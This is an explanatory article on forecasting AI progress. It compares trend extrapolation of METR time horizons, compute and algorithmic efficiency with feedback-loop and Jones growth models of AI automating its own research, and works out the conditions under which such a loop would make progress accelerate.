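# Feedback loops and outside trends in forecasts of AI research progress

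## The two kinds of forecast

A forecast of AI progress estimates how capable AI systems will be at a future date, or when they will reach a given level of ability. Forecasters mostly work from the same drivers: the computing power used for training, the quality of training methods, the number of researchers, and funding. They differ on what makes these drivers grow. Some extend past trends into the future regardless of what AI can do by then, for example by assuming that computing power keeps growing by the same factor each year. Others assume that AI does part of the research that produces the next AI, so the pace of progress depends on how capable AI already is.

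*A system dynamics glossary* (Ford, 2019) defines an exogenous quantity as one that affects a system but is not affected by it. An endogenous quantity is one that other parts of the system help determine. The two kinds of forecast differ on whether AI progress will continue at a rate set by exogenous inputs or whether AI's own contribution to research will change that rate. They can agree for several years and then diverge sharply, because a small contribution from AI has little visible effect at first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper by economists and AI researchers, reports that signs of such a contribution have appeared over the past year. It is harder to determine how large the contribution is and whether it is enough to speed up progress for long.

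### What forecasters count

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers a case in which the first AI to match top humans takes 10²⁹ operations to train. It estimates that human learning takes about 10²⁴, a hundred thousand times fewer.

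A gap of that size leaves room for better methods. Algorithmic efficiency measures this improvement as the factor by which the training compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen since a base year. For example, Cunningham and colleagues report that by 2026 better algorithms had cut the training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, by a factor of 700. With 2019 as the base year, algorithmic efficiency in 2026 is therefore 700, having grown by a factor of roughly 2.5 a year. This figure applies to one modest level of one ability, and gains may differ for larger models or for skills other than predicting text.

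Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a developer uses ten times as much compute as before, with methods three times as efficient, effective compute rises thirtyfold. Forecasters like the measure because it combines hardware and ideas in one number, though that number doesn't show which of them changed. Forethought estimated in March 2025 that effective training compute had recently been doubling about every three months.

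All of these describe what goes into a model. To measure what a model can do, researchers often use the time horizon, developed by the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take such a person two hours, though the model itself may finish in minutes. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, is a single score fitted to a model's results on many benchmarks. If one model has been tested on an easy and a medium benchmark, and another on the medium benchmark and a hard one, their results on the medium benchmark help to place both models on the same scale.

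Both measures have flaws, and their units differ. Steady growth means a constant number of points per year on the ECI and a constant doubling time for the time horizon, so a claim that progress is speeding up needs a stated unit.

### Stocks, flows and loops

The vocabulary for growth that feeds on itself comes largely from system dynamics, a field the engineer Jay Forrester founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1950s. Its two basic concepts are the stock, which is an amount that accumulates, and the flow, which adds to a stock or drains it. The water in a bathtub is a stock, and the water running from the tap is a flow.

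People get this wrong even though it sounds simple. *All models are wrong* (Sterman, 2002) describes an experiment in which graduate students at MIT saw a graph of the water entering and leaving a tub and had to sketch the amount in it. Only 36% drew it correctly, and many drew a water level that copied the ups and downs of the flow. A stock keeps rising while its inflow falls, as long as the inflow exceeds the outflow, just as a country's debt grows in a year when its deficit shrinks.

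In AI research, algorithmic efficiency is a stock and the improvements researchers find each month are a flow. If a laboratory dismissed half its researchers, its algorithms would improve more slowly but would not get worse. The chips in the world's data centres are also a stock, which each year's production adds to.

A feedback loop is a chain of causes that returns to its starting point. The loop is reinforcing if an increase leads to a further increase, and balancing if it leads to a decrease. An epidemic has both kinds of loop. Sick people infect others, who then infect more, but each infection also leaves fewer people to catch the disease. The reinforcing loop dominates early and the balancing loop late, so the total number of cases follows an S-shaped curve. AI research may also have a balancing loop if researchers find the easy improvements first, because each gain would then leave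 the next one harder to make.

Many loops also contain a delay, meaning that an effect arrives some time after its cause.

Loops matter for forecasting because the same curve can have an outside cause or an inside one. Richardson, in *Reflections on the Foundations of System Dynamics and Systems Thinking*, describes a model that Forrester published in 1968 of a company whose sales decline although its market has no limit. The company adds factory capacity only when customers wait longer than a target time, and it sets the target from its own past performance. As waiting times lengthen, the target rises too, so the company never feels pressure to expand, customers leave, and it shrinks. Its managers would probably blame a declining market, and someone who extended the sales curve would have no reason to disagree, but the remedy is to change the company's own rule. Richardson adds that a modeller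 who traces behaviour only to causes inside a system must end up with loops, since every chain of causes has to lead back to something already in the model.

### The loops in AI research

The central loop starts with better algorithms, which yield more capable AI from the same training compute. More capable AI can do more of the research, such as writing code, running experiments and suggesting what to try next. That raises the total research effort by people and machines combined, which produces better algorithms. Forethought calls this the software loop and uses "software" to mean everything except hardware, including training algorithms, fine-tuning after the main training run, synthetic data, and better use of computing power while a model is answering.

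The main delay in this loop is training a new leading model, which Forethought estimates takes about three months. Fine-tuning takes much less time. A loop's generation time is how long one improvement takes to start producing the next, and the software loop has the shortest.

Two slower loops involve hardware. In the chip-technology loop, AI takes over research and design at companies such as Nvidia (which designs AI chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which builds the machines TSMC uses). Better chips allow more computation and so more capable AI, which designs still better chips. Factories need many months to adopt the new technology and produce a stock of new chips before anyone benefits. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chips, whatever their design, and eventually also mine the raw materials and build new factories, each of which takes years.

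Forethought expects automation to reach the loops in the same order, starting with software. AI companies can watch their own staff at work and generate their own training data. Much chipmaking knowledge, however, passes between specialists inside other firms, and building a factory takes physical skills, an area where AI has advanced slowly. The delays could also shrink if AI finds faster ways to build.

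In another feedback loop, more capable AI earns more revenue, which developers spend on chips and data that make the next models more capable. Cunningham and colleagues note that this loop can describe a whole economy or a single firm, and they consider it self-evident that it already operates within firms. The loop does not require AI to do research, since an AI that only answered customers' questions would still earn money for the computers that train its successor. So a forecaster who extends the past growth of training compute as if it were an outside input is probably extending the result of a feedback loop.

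### What a loop diagram leaves open

The central loop can be drawn as a ring of arrows, with better algorithms leading to better AI and better AI leading to better algorithms. This diagram is far from enough to show that progress must accelerate, though it may seem to. System dynamicists worked out why when such diagrams became popular in their field.

Richardson's *Problems in Causal Loop Diagrams Revisited* restates a criticism he published in 1986. Many causal loop diagrams mark an arrow with an "S" if the second quantity moves in the same direction as the first. A diagram of an epidemic has such an arrow from the infection rate to the number of sick people. But in a simple version where nobody recovers, the number of sick people keeps rising late in the epidemic even though the infection rate is falling. The label is wrong because the infection rate is a flow into a stock, the number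 of sick people, and new infections always add to that stock, even when they slow down. Richardson argues that every loop contains at least one link like this, because every loop must contain a stock. A diagram that doesn't show stocks gives "at best only a loose story" about how the system behaves over time.

The arrow from research effort to better algorithms is a link of this kind. Doubling the effort raises the amount by which algorithmic efficiency improves each month, rather than doubling efficiency itself. Even with constant effort, efficiency rises because the improvements accumulate. A steady rise in algorithmic efficiency therefore does not by itself show that AI is contributing to its own progress, since a team of constant size with no help from AI could also have produced a rise.

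Marking the stocks and flows correctly removes the confusion, but the diagram still doesn't show how strong the loop is. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency is 1 and a year's research adds 0.1, which is 10% growth. Later, efficiency is 2, with the same number of human researchers and the same chips, but AI is more capable and helps more with the research. If the year's improvement is now 0.15, growth has slowed to 7.5%. If it is 0.2, growth is still 10%, and if it is 0.3, growth has risen to 15%. All three cases have the same reinforcing loop, since the yearly improvement has grown along with the stock, but the loop's strength determines whether growth slows, holds steady or speeds up. Cunningham and colleagues derive these three cases formally. Only the third case is self-sustaining acceleration, in which growth keeps speeding up while all outside inputs stay fixed.

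How much this counts against diagrams is a matter of taste. In *Causality and diagrams for system dynamics*, Schaffernicht objects that nobody can simulate a loop diagram or read behaviour over time from it, and would not let beginners use one. Richardson is less critical and accepts diagrams with plus and minus signs and a box around each obvious stock. Cunningham and colleagues, who cite Richardson's 1986 article, use diagrams in which accumulation has its own symbol and each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed. Those numbers turn the diagram into a set of equations.

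### Where the models come from

Most models of takeoff that contain loops do not come from system dynamics. (Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating part of AI research to far exceeding human researchers.) They come from growth economics, and in particular from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which researchers and the existing stock of ideas together produce new ideas. Applied to AI, with A for algorithmic efficiency and L for research labour, the model reads

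dA/dt = f(A, L).

The left side of the equation is the flow of improvements per unit of time, and A is the stock into which they accumulate. A also appears on the right side, which forms the feedback loop. A system dynamicist would write the same equation. Sterman recalls reviewers complaining that his chapters on stocks and flows were remedial calculus, and the complaint had some mathematical merit.

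System dynamicists tend to simulate, and they pay close attention to delays and to the rules people use to make decisions. Growth economists instead look for a few elasticities they can estimate from data, and work out what pattern of growth follows. In the basic equations of Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, AI capability responds at once to better algorithms, without a three-month wait for a training run. Such equations are better for studying whether growth will speed up than for estimating how many months the first few rounds will take.

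The idea of the feedback loop predates both the data and the equations for AI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He gave no rates, and his argument leaves out the possibility that each improvement is harder to find than the last.

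Forecasters who wanted dates extrapolated trends instead. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, estimated how many operations per second the human brain performs and extended the trend in computer hardware until it reached that number. Moravec estimated 2010 in 1988, then moved the date to 2040 in 1999. At about the same time, Kurzweil estimated the late 2020s. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra refined the approach in a report on "biological anchors". She estimated the compute needed to train a system comparable to the brain, rather than to run one, and converted expected algorithmic progress into its equivalent in compute. Her median date was 2050. In all of these forecasts, the forecaster supplied the rates at which the drivers of progress grew.

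Tom Davidson's 2023 model combined the two approaches. Like Cotra's, it set a requirement in effective compute, but it also let AI take over a growing share of research tasks in both software and hardware, so progress towards the requirement sped up further progress. Cunningham and colleagues name Davidson's model and a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion and colleagues on automation and explosive economic growth as foundations of the economic literature on the subject.

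Few models are purely of one kind. The simplest feedback model of Cunningham and colleagues treats human labour and training compute as exogenous and determines only algorithmic progress within the model. A later version also determines compute and data within the model, through revenue. Trend forecasts are mixed too, though less visibly. Past capabilities already reflect whatever help AI gave researchers in those years, so extending the trend assumes that this help will continue to have a similar effect.

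Sterman holds that almost nothing is truly exogenous. He gives the example of the weather, citing research in which the chance of rain near the eastern seaboard of the United States follows a seven-day cycle, probably because of weekday pollution. A modeller who followed this view would move every driver of AI progress inside the model, but would then need a number for each addition. To include the economic loops, Cunningham and colleagues need five more elasticities, including how much economic output rises with AI capability and how much capability rises with data.

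## Forecasting by extending trends

To make a trend forecast, a forecaster chooses a measure of AI progress, fits a straight line to the logarithms of its past values by date, and chooses a threshold that would matter if AI reached it. The forecast is the date when the line crosses the threshold. Taking logarithms helps because it turns the steepening curve of a quantity that grows by the same factor every year into a straight line.

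With Y₀ for the present value of the measure, Y* for the threshold and D for the doubling time, the time left until the crossing is

D × log₂(Y* / Y₀).

The logarithm counts the doublings still to come, and multiplying by D turns them into days.

### When AI could do a month's work

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, uses a threshold of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. Kwa, West and colleagues chose it partly because new employees often begin to create value after about a month, once they know how things are done. An AI with that horizon might likewise be able to learn what it needs to know on the job.

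The extrapolation starts from METR's (2026) estimate of a 50% horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The threshold of 10,020 minutes is about 31 times as long, so reaching it would take just under five doublings. The table shows when that would happen at three doubling times from METR's work.

| Doubling time | Release dates of the models fitted | Time needed | Date of a 167-hour horizon |
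|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 2019 to early 2025 | 1,029 days | September 2028 |
| 131 days | 2023 to 2025 | 651 days | September 2027 |
| 89 days | 2024 to 2025 | 442 days | February 2027 |

The dates span 19 months, although all three rows start from the same model and aim for the same threshold.

Errors in the starting value affect the forecast less. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, according to the update log of its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If the true horizon of Opus 4.5 were 20% shorter than estimated, each forecast date would move back by a third of a doubling time, or one to two months.

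The choice of threshold can matter more, because how much work gets done in a month depends on who does it. On a small set of tasks from METR's own codebase, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. METR's task lengths are closer to the contractors' times, so a forecaster who means a month of work by an experienced maintainer should add between two and four doublings. That adds 1.3 to 2.4 years if the doubling time is 207 days, or 7 to 12 months if it is 89 days.

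A fuller forecast would give a range and take the date from the fitted line instead of starting from one model. Kwa and colleagues randomly altered their data 10,000 times for each source of noise and recalculated the date each time. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide, while extending the trend from 2024 and 2025 alone gave a date of about 2027. They warn that the interval leaves out most of their uncertainty, which is about whether the trend will change and whether the tasks resemble real work.

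### How METR measures the horizon

The original set had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning. One of the shortest, which takes a person three seconds, was to pick out the shell script from four file names. One of the hard ones, which takes eight hours, was to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing custom code for graphics chips. Skilled professionals with about five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. Kwa and colleagues defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, and estimated it themselves for 21 tasks that no person had attempted.

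Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and a program scored every attempt as a success or a failure. To get from these scores to a horizon, Kwa and colleagues fitted the curve

p = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and equals one half when its input is zero. A task of length h makes the input zero, so h is the 50% horizon. The other number, β, describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

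The horizons ran from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Fitting a straight line to their logarithms gave the doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

In January 2026 METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old set and 131 on the new one. For those released since 2024, it was 109 days on the old set and 89 on the new one. Mostly the same models were tested on both sets, but the new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Over the full period since 2019, the doubling time stayed at 196 days, though METR had to reuse the old estimates for the earliest models. The gap between 207 and 89 days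 therefore depends partly on which years the trend line covers and partly on which tasks METR used.

The new set also had too few hard tasks to measure the best models reliably. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and few tasks were left that the best models failed. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just 5 of those. Even Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes had a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

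METR has since tried to raise the ceiling in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this November update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and more open-ended work. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse where success depends on judgement. For example, when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

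Difficulty may not rise smoothly as tasks get longer, however. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains and look the same on METR's chart. Among tasks that take several weeks, difficulty could level off again or rise unusually steeply.

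Nguyen and Fithian's results still support the overall trend. When they plotted each model's estimated ability directly, without converting it into minutes, they got almost the same chart as METR after rescaling. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested the effect of uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In the example above, such an error would shift the date by about eight months with the 207-day doubling time and three and a half months with the 89-day one, which is less than the difference made by the choice of years.

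### Trends in compute and algorithms

Forecasters can also extend trends in the drivers of capability, of which training compute is the best documented. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total. For AI models of all kinds since 2010, it estimates 4.4-fold growth a year and attributes most of that growth to higher spending. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* recommends four- to fivefold annual growth as the baseline for forecasts, before any allowance for bottlenecks or speed-ups. This baseline treats compute growth as an exogenous trend.

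The supply of chips has grown more slowly. Epoch AI's 2026 figures show that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If training runs kept growing fivefold a year and chip sales 2.5-fold, and runs stayed the same length, the largest run's share of the world's new chips would have to double every year, growing about a thousandfold in ten years.

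Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure because nobody can observe it directly. Researchers measure how much models have improved, estimate how much of the gain extra compute would have produced on its own, and credit the rest to algorithms. That remainder, which economists call a residual, contains everything compute doesn't explain, including better data and errors in measuring compute or capability. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that better data accounts for most of the residual.

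Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) calculate the residual from METR's horizons in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They estimate that 1% more training compute with unchanged algorithms lengthens the horizon by about 0.45%. With a doubling time of 207 days, the horizon grows 3.4-fold a year, and compute alone would have to grow about 15-fold a year to produce that. If compute actually grew 4.4-fold, better algorithms must have had the same effect as a further 3.4-fold increase in compute. Using their own data on compute and horizons, Whitfill and colleagues estimate this algorithmic factor at 3.5 a year, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37.

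The interval is wide partly because the result is sensitive to the elasticity. An elasticity of 0.35 instead of 0.45 would have raised the result of the calculation above from 3.4 to 7.5. Faster horizon growth also raises the result. With compute growing fivefold a year, the 131-day doubling time implies a residual of about 14-fold a year, and the 89-day doubling time implies more than a hundredfold. A hundredfold improvement in algorithms in one year is hard to believe. The elasticity comes from two older families of models, and newer training methods may lengthen horizons in ways it doesn't capture.

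Other estimates differ largely because they count different things. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) looked only at pre-training, the main training run in which a model learns to predict text. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The common figure of about threefold a year comes from this result. The 3.5-fold estimate also includes what developers do to a model after pre-training, since those steps affect how it does on METR's tasks. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts software progress as a whole closer to tenfold a year, with substantial uncertainty.

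*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a much higher range of 16- to 60-fold per year. It covers 2023 to 2025, includes post-training, and tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given level of capability. Other developers have often already reached these levels, so the measure describes how quickly the compute needed to catch up falls. Progress at the frontier could be slower.

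Agreement between estimates can mislead too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of algorithmic progress, all about three- to fourfold a year, and questions what they measure. They are the pre-training figure, a guess by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, and an estimate based on the falling price of running openly available models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) shows that some algorithms save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so there may be no single yearly rate.

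Much of this disagreement doesn't affect a simple forecast. Past growth in capability is known, so a higher estimate of algorithmic progress means each tenfold increase in effective compute produced less capability. As long as compute and algorithms both stay on trend, the forecast is the same. How much each contributed matters once one of them slows down.

### If compute slows down

Whitfill and colleagues built their model for this situation. It turns the trend into a forecast of the horizon, conditional on the path of compute that the forecaster supplies.

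The model makes two main assumptions. The time horizon depends only on effective compute, A × C, where A is algorithmic efficiency and C is training compute. And algorithms improve according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ,

where E is experimental compute, which researchers use to test ideas before the final training run. The exponent λ describes how much faster progress becomes with more experiments, and β how much harder improvements become to find as A rises.

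Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate stays constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, which happens when A grows λ/β times as fast as E. If A grows more slowly than that, the fraction rises and A's growth speeds up, and if A grows faster, its growth slows down. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that about half of any gap between A's growth rate and this steady rate closes within months. One per cent more experimental compute therefore eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by λ/β per cent.

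If training and experimental compute also grow at the same rate, g, then effective compute grows at g(1 + λ/β). Multiplying this rate by the elasticity of the horizon to compute gives the growth rate of the horizon. Every term except g is constant, so halving the growth rate of compute halves that of the horizon, and a doubling time of 7 months would become 14 months.

Compute has such a large effect because it contributes both directly, through training, and indirectly, through the experiments that improve algorithms. The model doesn't include AI doing research. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments, not researchers, limit progress, and they acknowledge that this rules out AI accelerating itself through software alone. They also tried a version that includes human researchers. Using estimates for OpenAI, where staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year, they found that halving the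 growth of compute cut the growth of the horizon by about 45%, not much less than the original 50%.

To check that the elasticity is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes from the same family, which the developer had trained with the same algorithms. In Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, the logarithm of the horizon rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, though the line leveled off slightly for the largest models. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks, or 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently the developers had used their compute. They consider the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive, since it covers only two families and most of the horizons are inferred from other benchmarks.

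The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. The 50% horizon then reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than on the simple trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because less of the progress towards them happens before the slowdown begins. If the levelling off in the largest models is real, the delays grow, and a one-week horizon would arrive seven years late instead of two.

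These dates are already somewhat old. They use horizon data up to 2025 and a doubling time of about seven months. A forecaster who starts from the faster recent trend would expect AI to pass more milestones before growth in compute slows.

### How far to trust the line

The main attraction of a trend forecast is that a line needs only two numbers, a slope and a starting point, and both come from the data. A model with feedback loops needs an elasticity for every link, some of which nobody has measured well. METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line on an ordinary scale or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

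New data can also prove a trend line wrong. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, tests a trend by fitting it only to models released before a cut-off date and comparing its predictions with the models that followed. The test leaves out any model with a horizon above 16 hours.

Such tests take time, though. On METR's newer tasks, o3 has a horizon of 121 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 came out 222 days later. By then the horizon should have reached about 250 minutes if it doubled every 207 days, 390 if it doubled every 131 days, and 680 if it doubled every 89 days. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval that includes all three predictions. This one result therefore couldn't distinguish even the slowest trend from the fastest. A longer series of models works better because the models mostly share the same errors. An unusually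 easy set of tasks, for example, raises every model's horizon, which changes the height of the trend line more than its slope.

This makes the choice of years the weakest part of the method. In August 2025, Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, 185 for 2024 and 210 over the longer run. A shorter window shows a change sooner but contains fewer models. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their trend for 2024 and 2025 because it included only seven frontier models. The Epoch Capabilities Index also began to rise faster in 2024, which is a reason to prefer recent years, but a forecaster who does so assumes that whatever caused the change will last.

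The line would bend down if developers could no longer keep raising their spending on compute, and it might bend up because of how METR defines the horizon. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI that outperformed people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if AI does reach that level, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than a constant doubling time allows. The hyperbola's poor fit is only weak evidence against such a speedup, since METR's comparison stopped in March 2025 and the curve might steepen only at much longer horizons.

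Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI does far worse on real research than METR's chart implies. He reports that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the chart's trend. The success rates in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, support his claim about the level of performance. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their 50% horizon was at most a few hours. By contrast, the best models METR tested had already reached the 16-hour ceiling on its cleaner tasks.

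The same figures are weaker evidence against the trend. In March the agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long, so the length of task they could handle at success rates in that range had more than doubled in seven months. Similarly, Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at about the same pace as on cleaner ones. A forecaster can keep the slope and start from a lower value, provided the gap between clean and messy work doesn't widen, but according to Naam it is widening at 80% success.

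### The feedback already in the line

Extending a trend does not assume that AI contributes nothing to research, because past capabilities already reflect AI's help. Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months. AI may have given researchers no help, or its help may have shortened the doubling time from ten months to seven. The data and the trend line are the same in both cases, so the forecast is too.

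The forecaster assumes that AI will keep adding the same amount to the growth rate. This could happen even if AI gets better at research every year, as long as improvements become harder to find at a pace that offsets the extra help. The forecast fails if one effect grows faster than the other.

How much feedback a trend line reflects depends on the years it covers. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR investigated Anthropic, found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If that is right, a line through recent models reflects much more feedback than one that starts in 2019. A forecaster who extends the recent line assumes that AI's larger contribution will continue.

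The compute-slowdown model includes some feedback, although its equations don't represent AI doing research. Whitfill and colleagues estimate the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth from 2018 to 2025 data, so the ratio counts any horizon growth due to AI's help in those years as an effect of compute. If AI kept helping while compute growth slowed, the delays would be shorter than the model projects.

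AI's past contribution also matters when a forecaster adds feedback to a trend. Suppose the horizon doubles twice a year, AI's help accounts for a quarter of a doubling a year, and the forecaster expects that help to triple to three quarters. Adding three quarters to the existing trend gives 2.75 doublings a year, which counts the first quarter twice. The correct figure is 2.5, but to calculate it the forecaster has to know how much of the past trend came from AI, which can't be determined from the trend alone.

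## When feedback makes progress accelerate

Forecasters can use Charles Jones's growth model to tell whether AI's help with research will outpace the growing difficulty of finding improvements. The model gives each effect its own exponent, so forecasters can answer the question by comparing a few numbers.

### The Jones law

For AI, the model reads

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β).

The left side of the equation is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, A. R is research effort, the combined work of all the people and machines looking for improvements. Most versions include a constant for researcher productivity, but it equals 1 if R is measured in suitable units.

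The exponent λ describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as much in a year. If it is 0.5, doubling the yearly gain takes four times as many researchers, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's work and need more coordination. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect.

The exponent β describes how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. If β is 0, the yearly gain is proportional to A, so a constant research effort produces constant percentage growth. If β is 1, a constant effort adds the same amount every year, so going from 2 to 4 takes twice as long as going from 1 to 2. If β is above 1, the amount added shrinks each year. Economists call this the fishing-out effect, because researchers tend to find the easiest ideas first. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady growth has required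 ever more research effort in industries from farming to semiconductors.

If an outside cause, such as hiring, makes R grow at a steady rate, A eventually grows λ/β times as fast, just as it did with experimental compute in the compute-slowdown model. This ratio is the returns to research, r. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2, and 1% more effort eventually raises A by 1.2%. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the conventional test for an intelligence explosion, which uses this relationship to infer that r is above 1 if algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown.

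### When AI does the research

Now let research effort depend on AI. Write R = X × A^k, where X stands for the outside inputs, such as human researchers and chips, and k is the percentage by which research effort rises when A rises by one per cent. This k combines two elasticities, because better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI does more research. With X fixed at 1, the law becomes

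dA/dt = A^(kλ) × A^(1−β) = A^(1+kλ−β).

Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = A^(kλ−β).

If kλ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as A rises. Growth slows down if kλ is smaller than β and stays constant if the two are equal. The loop strength, r × k, equals kλ divided by β, so self-sustaining acceleration requires a loop strength above 1.

Human population growth is a rough precedent for such acceleration, since more people produce more ideas about farming, which help feed more people. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) lists the population's doublings since the year 0, when about 200 million people were alive. The first took 1,100 years, and the next four took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, with the last ending in 2000. Growth has slowed since then, largely because families in richer societies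 have fewer children. In the notation above, k fell because more output no longer brought a matching increase in people.

In AI research, k depends on how much of the work AI does. If AI does none, k is 0, and with fixed outside inputs growth must slow down whenever β is above 0. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord explains why a k of 1 is a natural starting point for full automation. The amount of AI labour is the available compute multiplied by how efficiently AI uses it. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, provided the gains apply to running models as well as training them. With k at 1, the loop strength is r.

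Ord calls this a labour explosion, because the AI researchers become more numerous but no smarter. He considers it something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill include such gains by counting an improvement as one doubling of software if it helps research as much as doubling efficiency would. Their r is therefore already the loop strength, and they estimate it at around 1 for software.

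### Doublings that lengthen or shrink

A small difference in loop strength leads to very different futures. In the table, β is set to 1, so the loop strength is kλ, and the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency is assumed to take a year.

| | Loop strength 0.7 | Loop strength 1.0 | Loop strength 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 14.8 months | 12 months | 10.4 months |
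| Fifth doubling | 28 months | 12 months | 6.9 months |
| Tenth doubling | 78 months | 12 months | 3.4 months |
| All ten doublings | 30 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |

With a loop strength of 0.7, the growth rate is proportional to A^(−0.3). Each time A doubles, the growth rate falls by a factor of 2^0.3, or 1.23, so the next doubling takes 1.23 times as long. Progress never stops, but it keeps slowing in percentage terms. With a loop strength of 1.2, the growth rate is proportional to A^0.2, and each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last.

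Because these times shrink by a constant factor, they have a finite sum even if the doublings never end:

1 + 0.87 + 0.76 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 7.7.

Infinitely many doublings therefore take only about 7.7 times as long as the first, and A passes every finite value by about 7.7 years, a point mathematicians call a singularity.

This can't happen, since infinite algorithmic efficiency would mean training an AI without any computation. Even perfect algorithms need some operations to take in their training data, and every operation takes time and energy. Ord lists several limits that AI could reach earlier. For example, the best possible neural network may be far worse than some other design using the same compute, and the available training data may contain little about many subjects.

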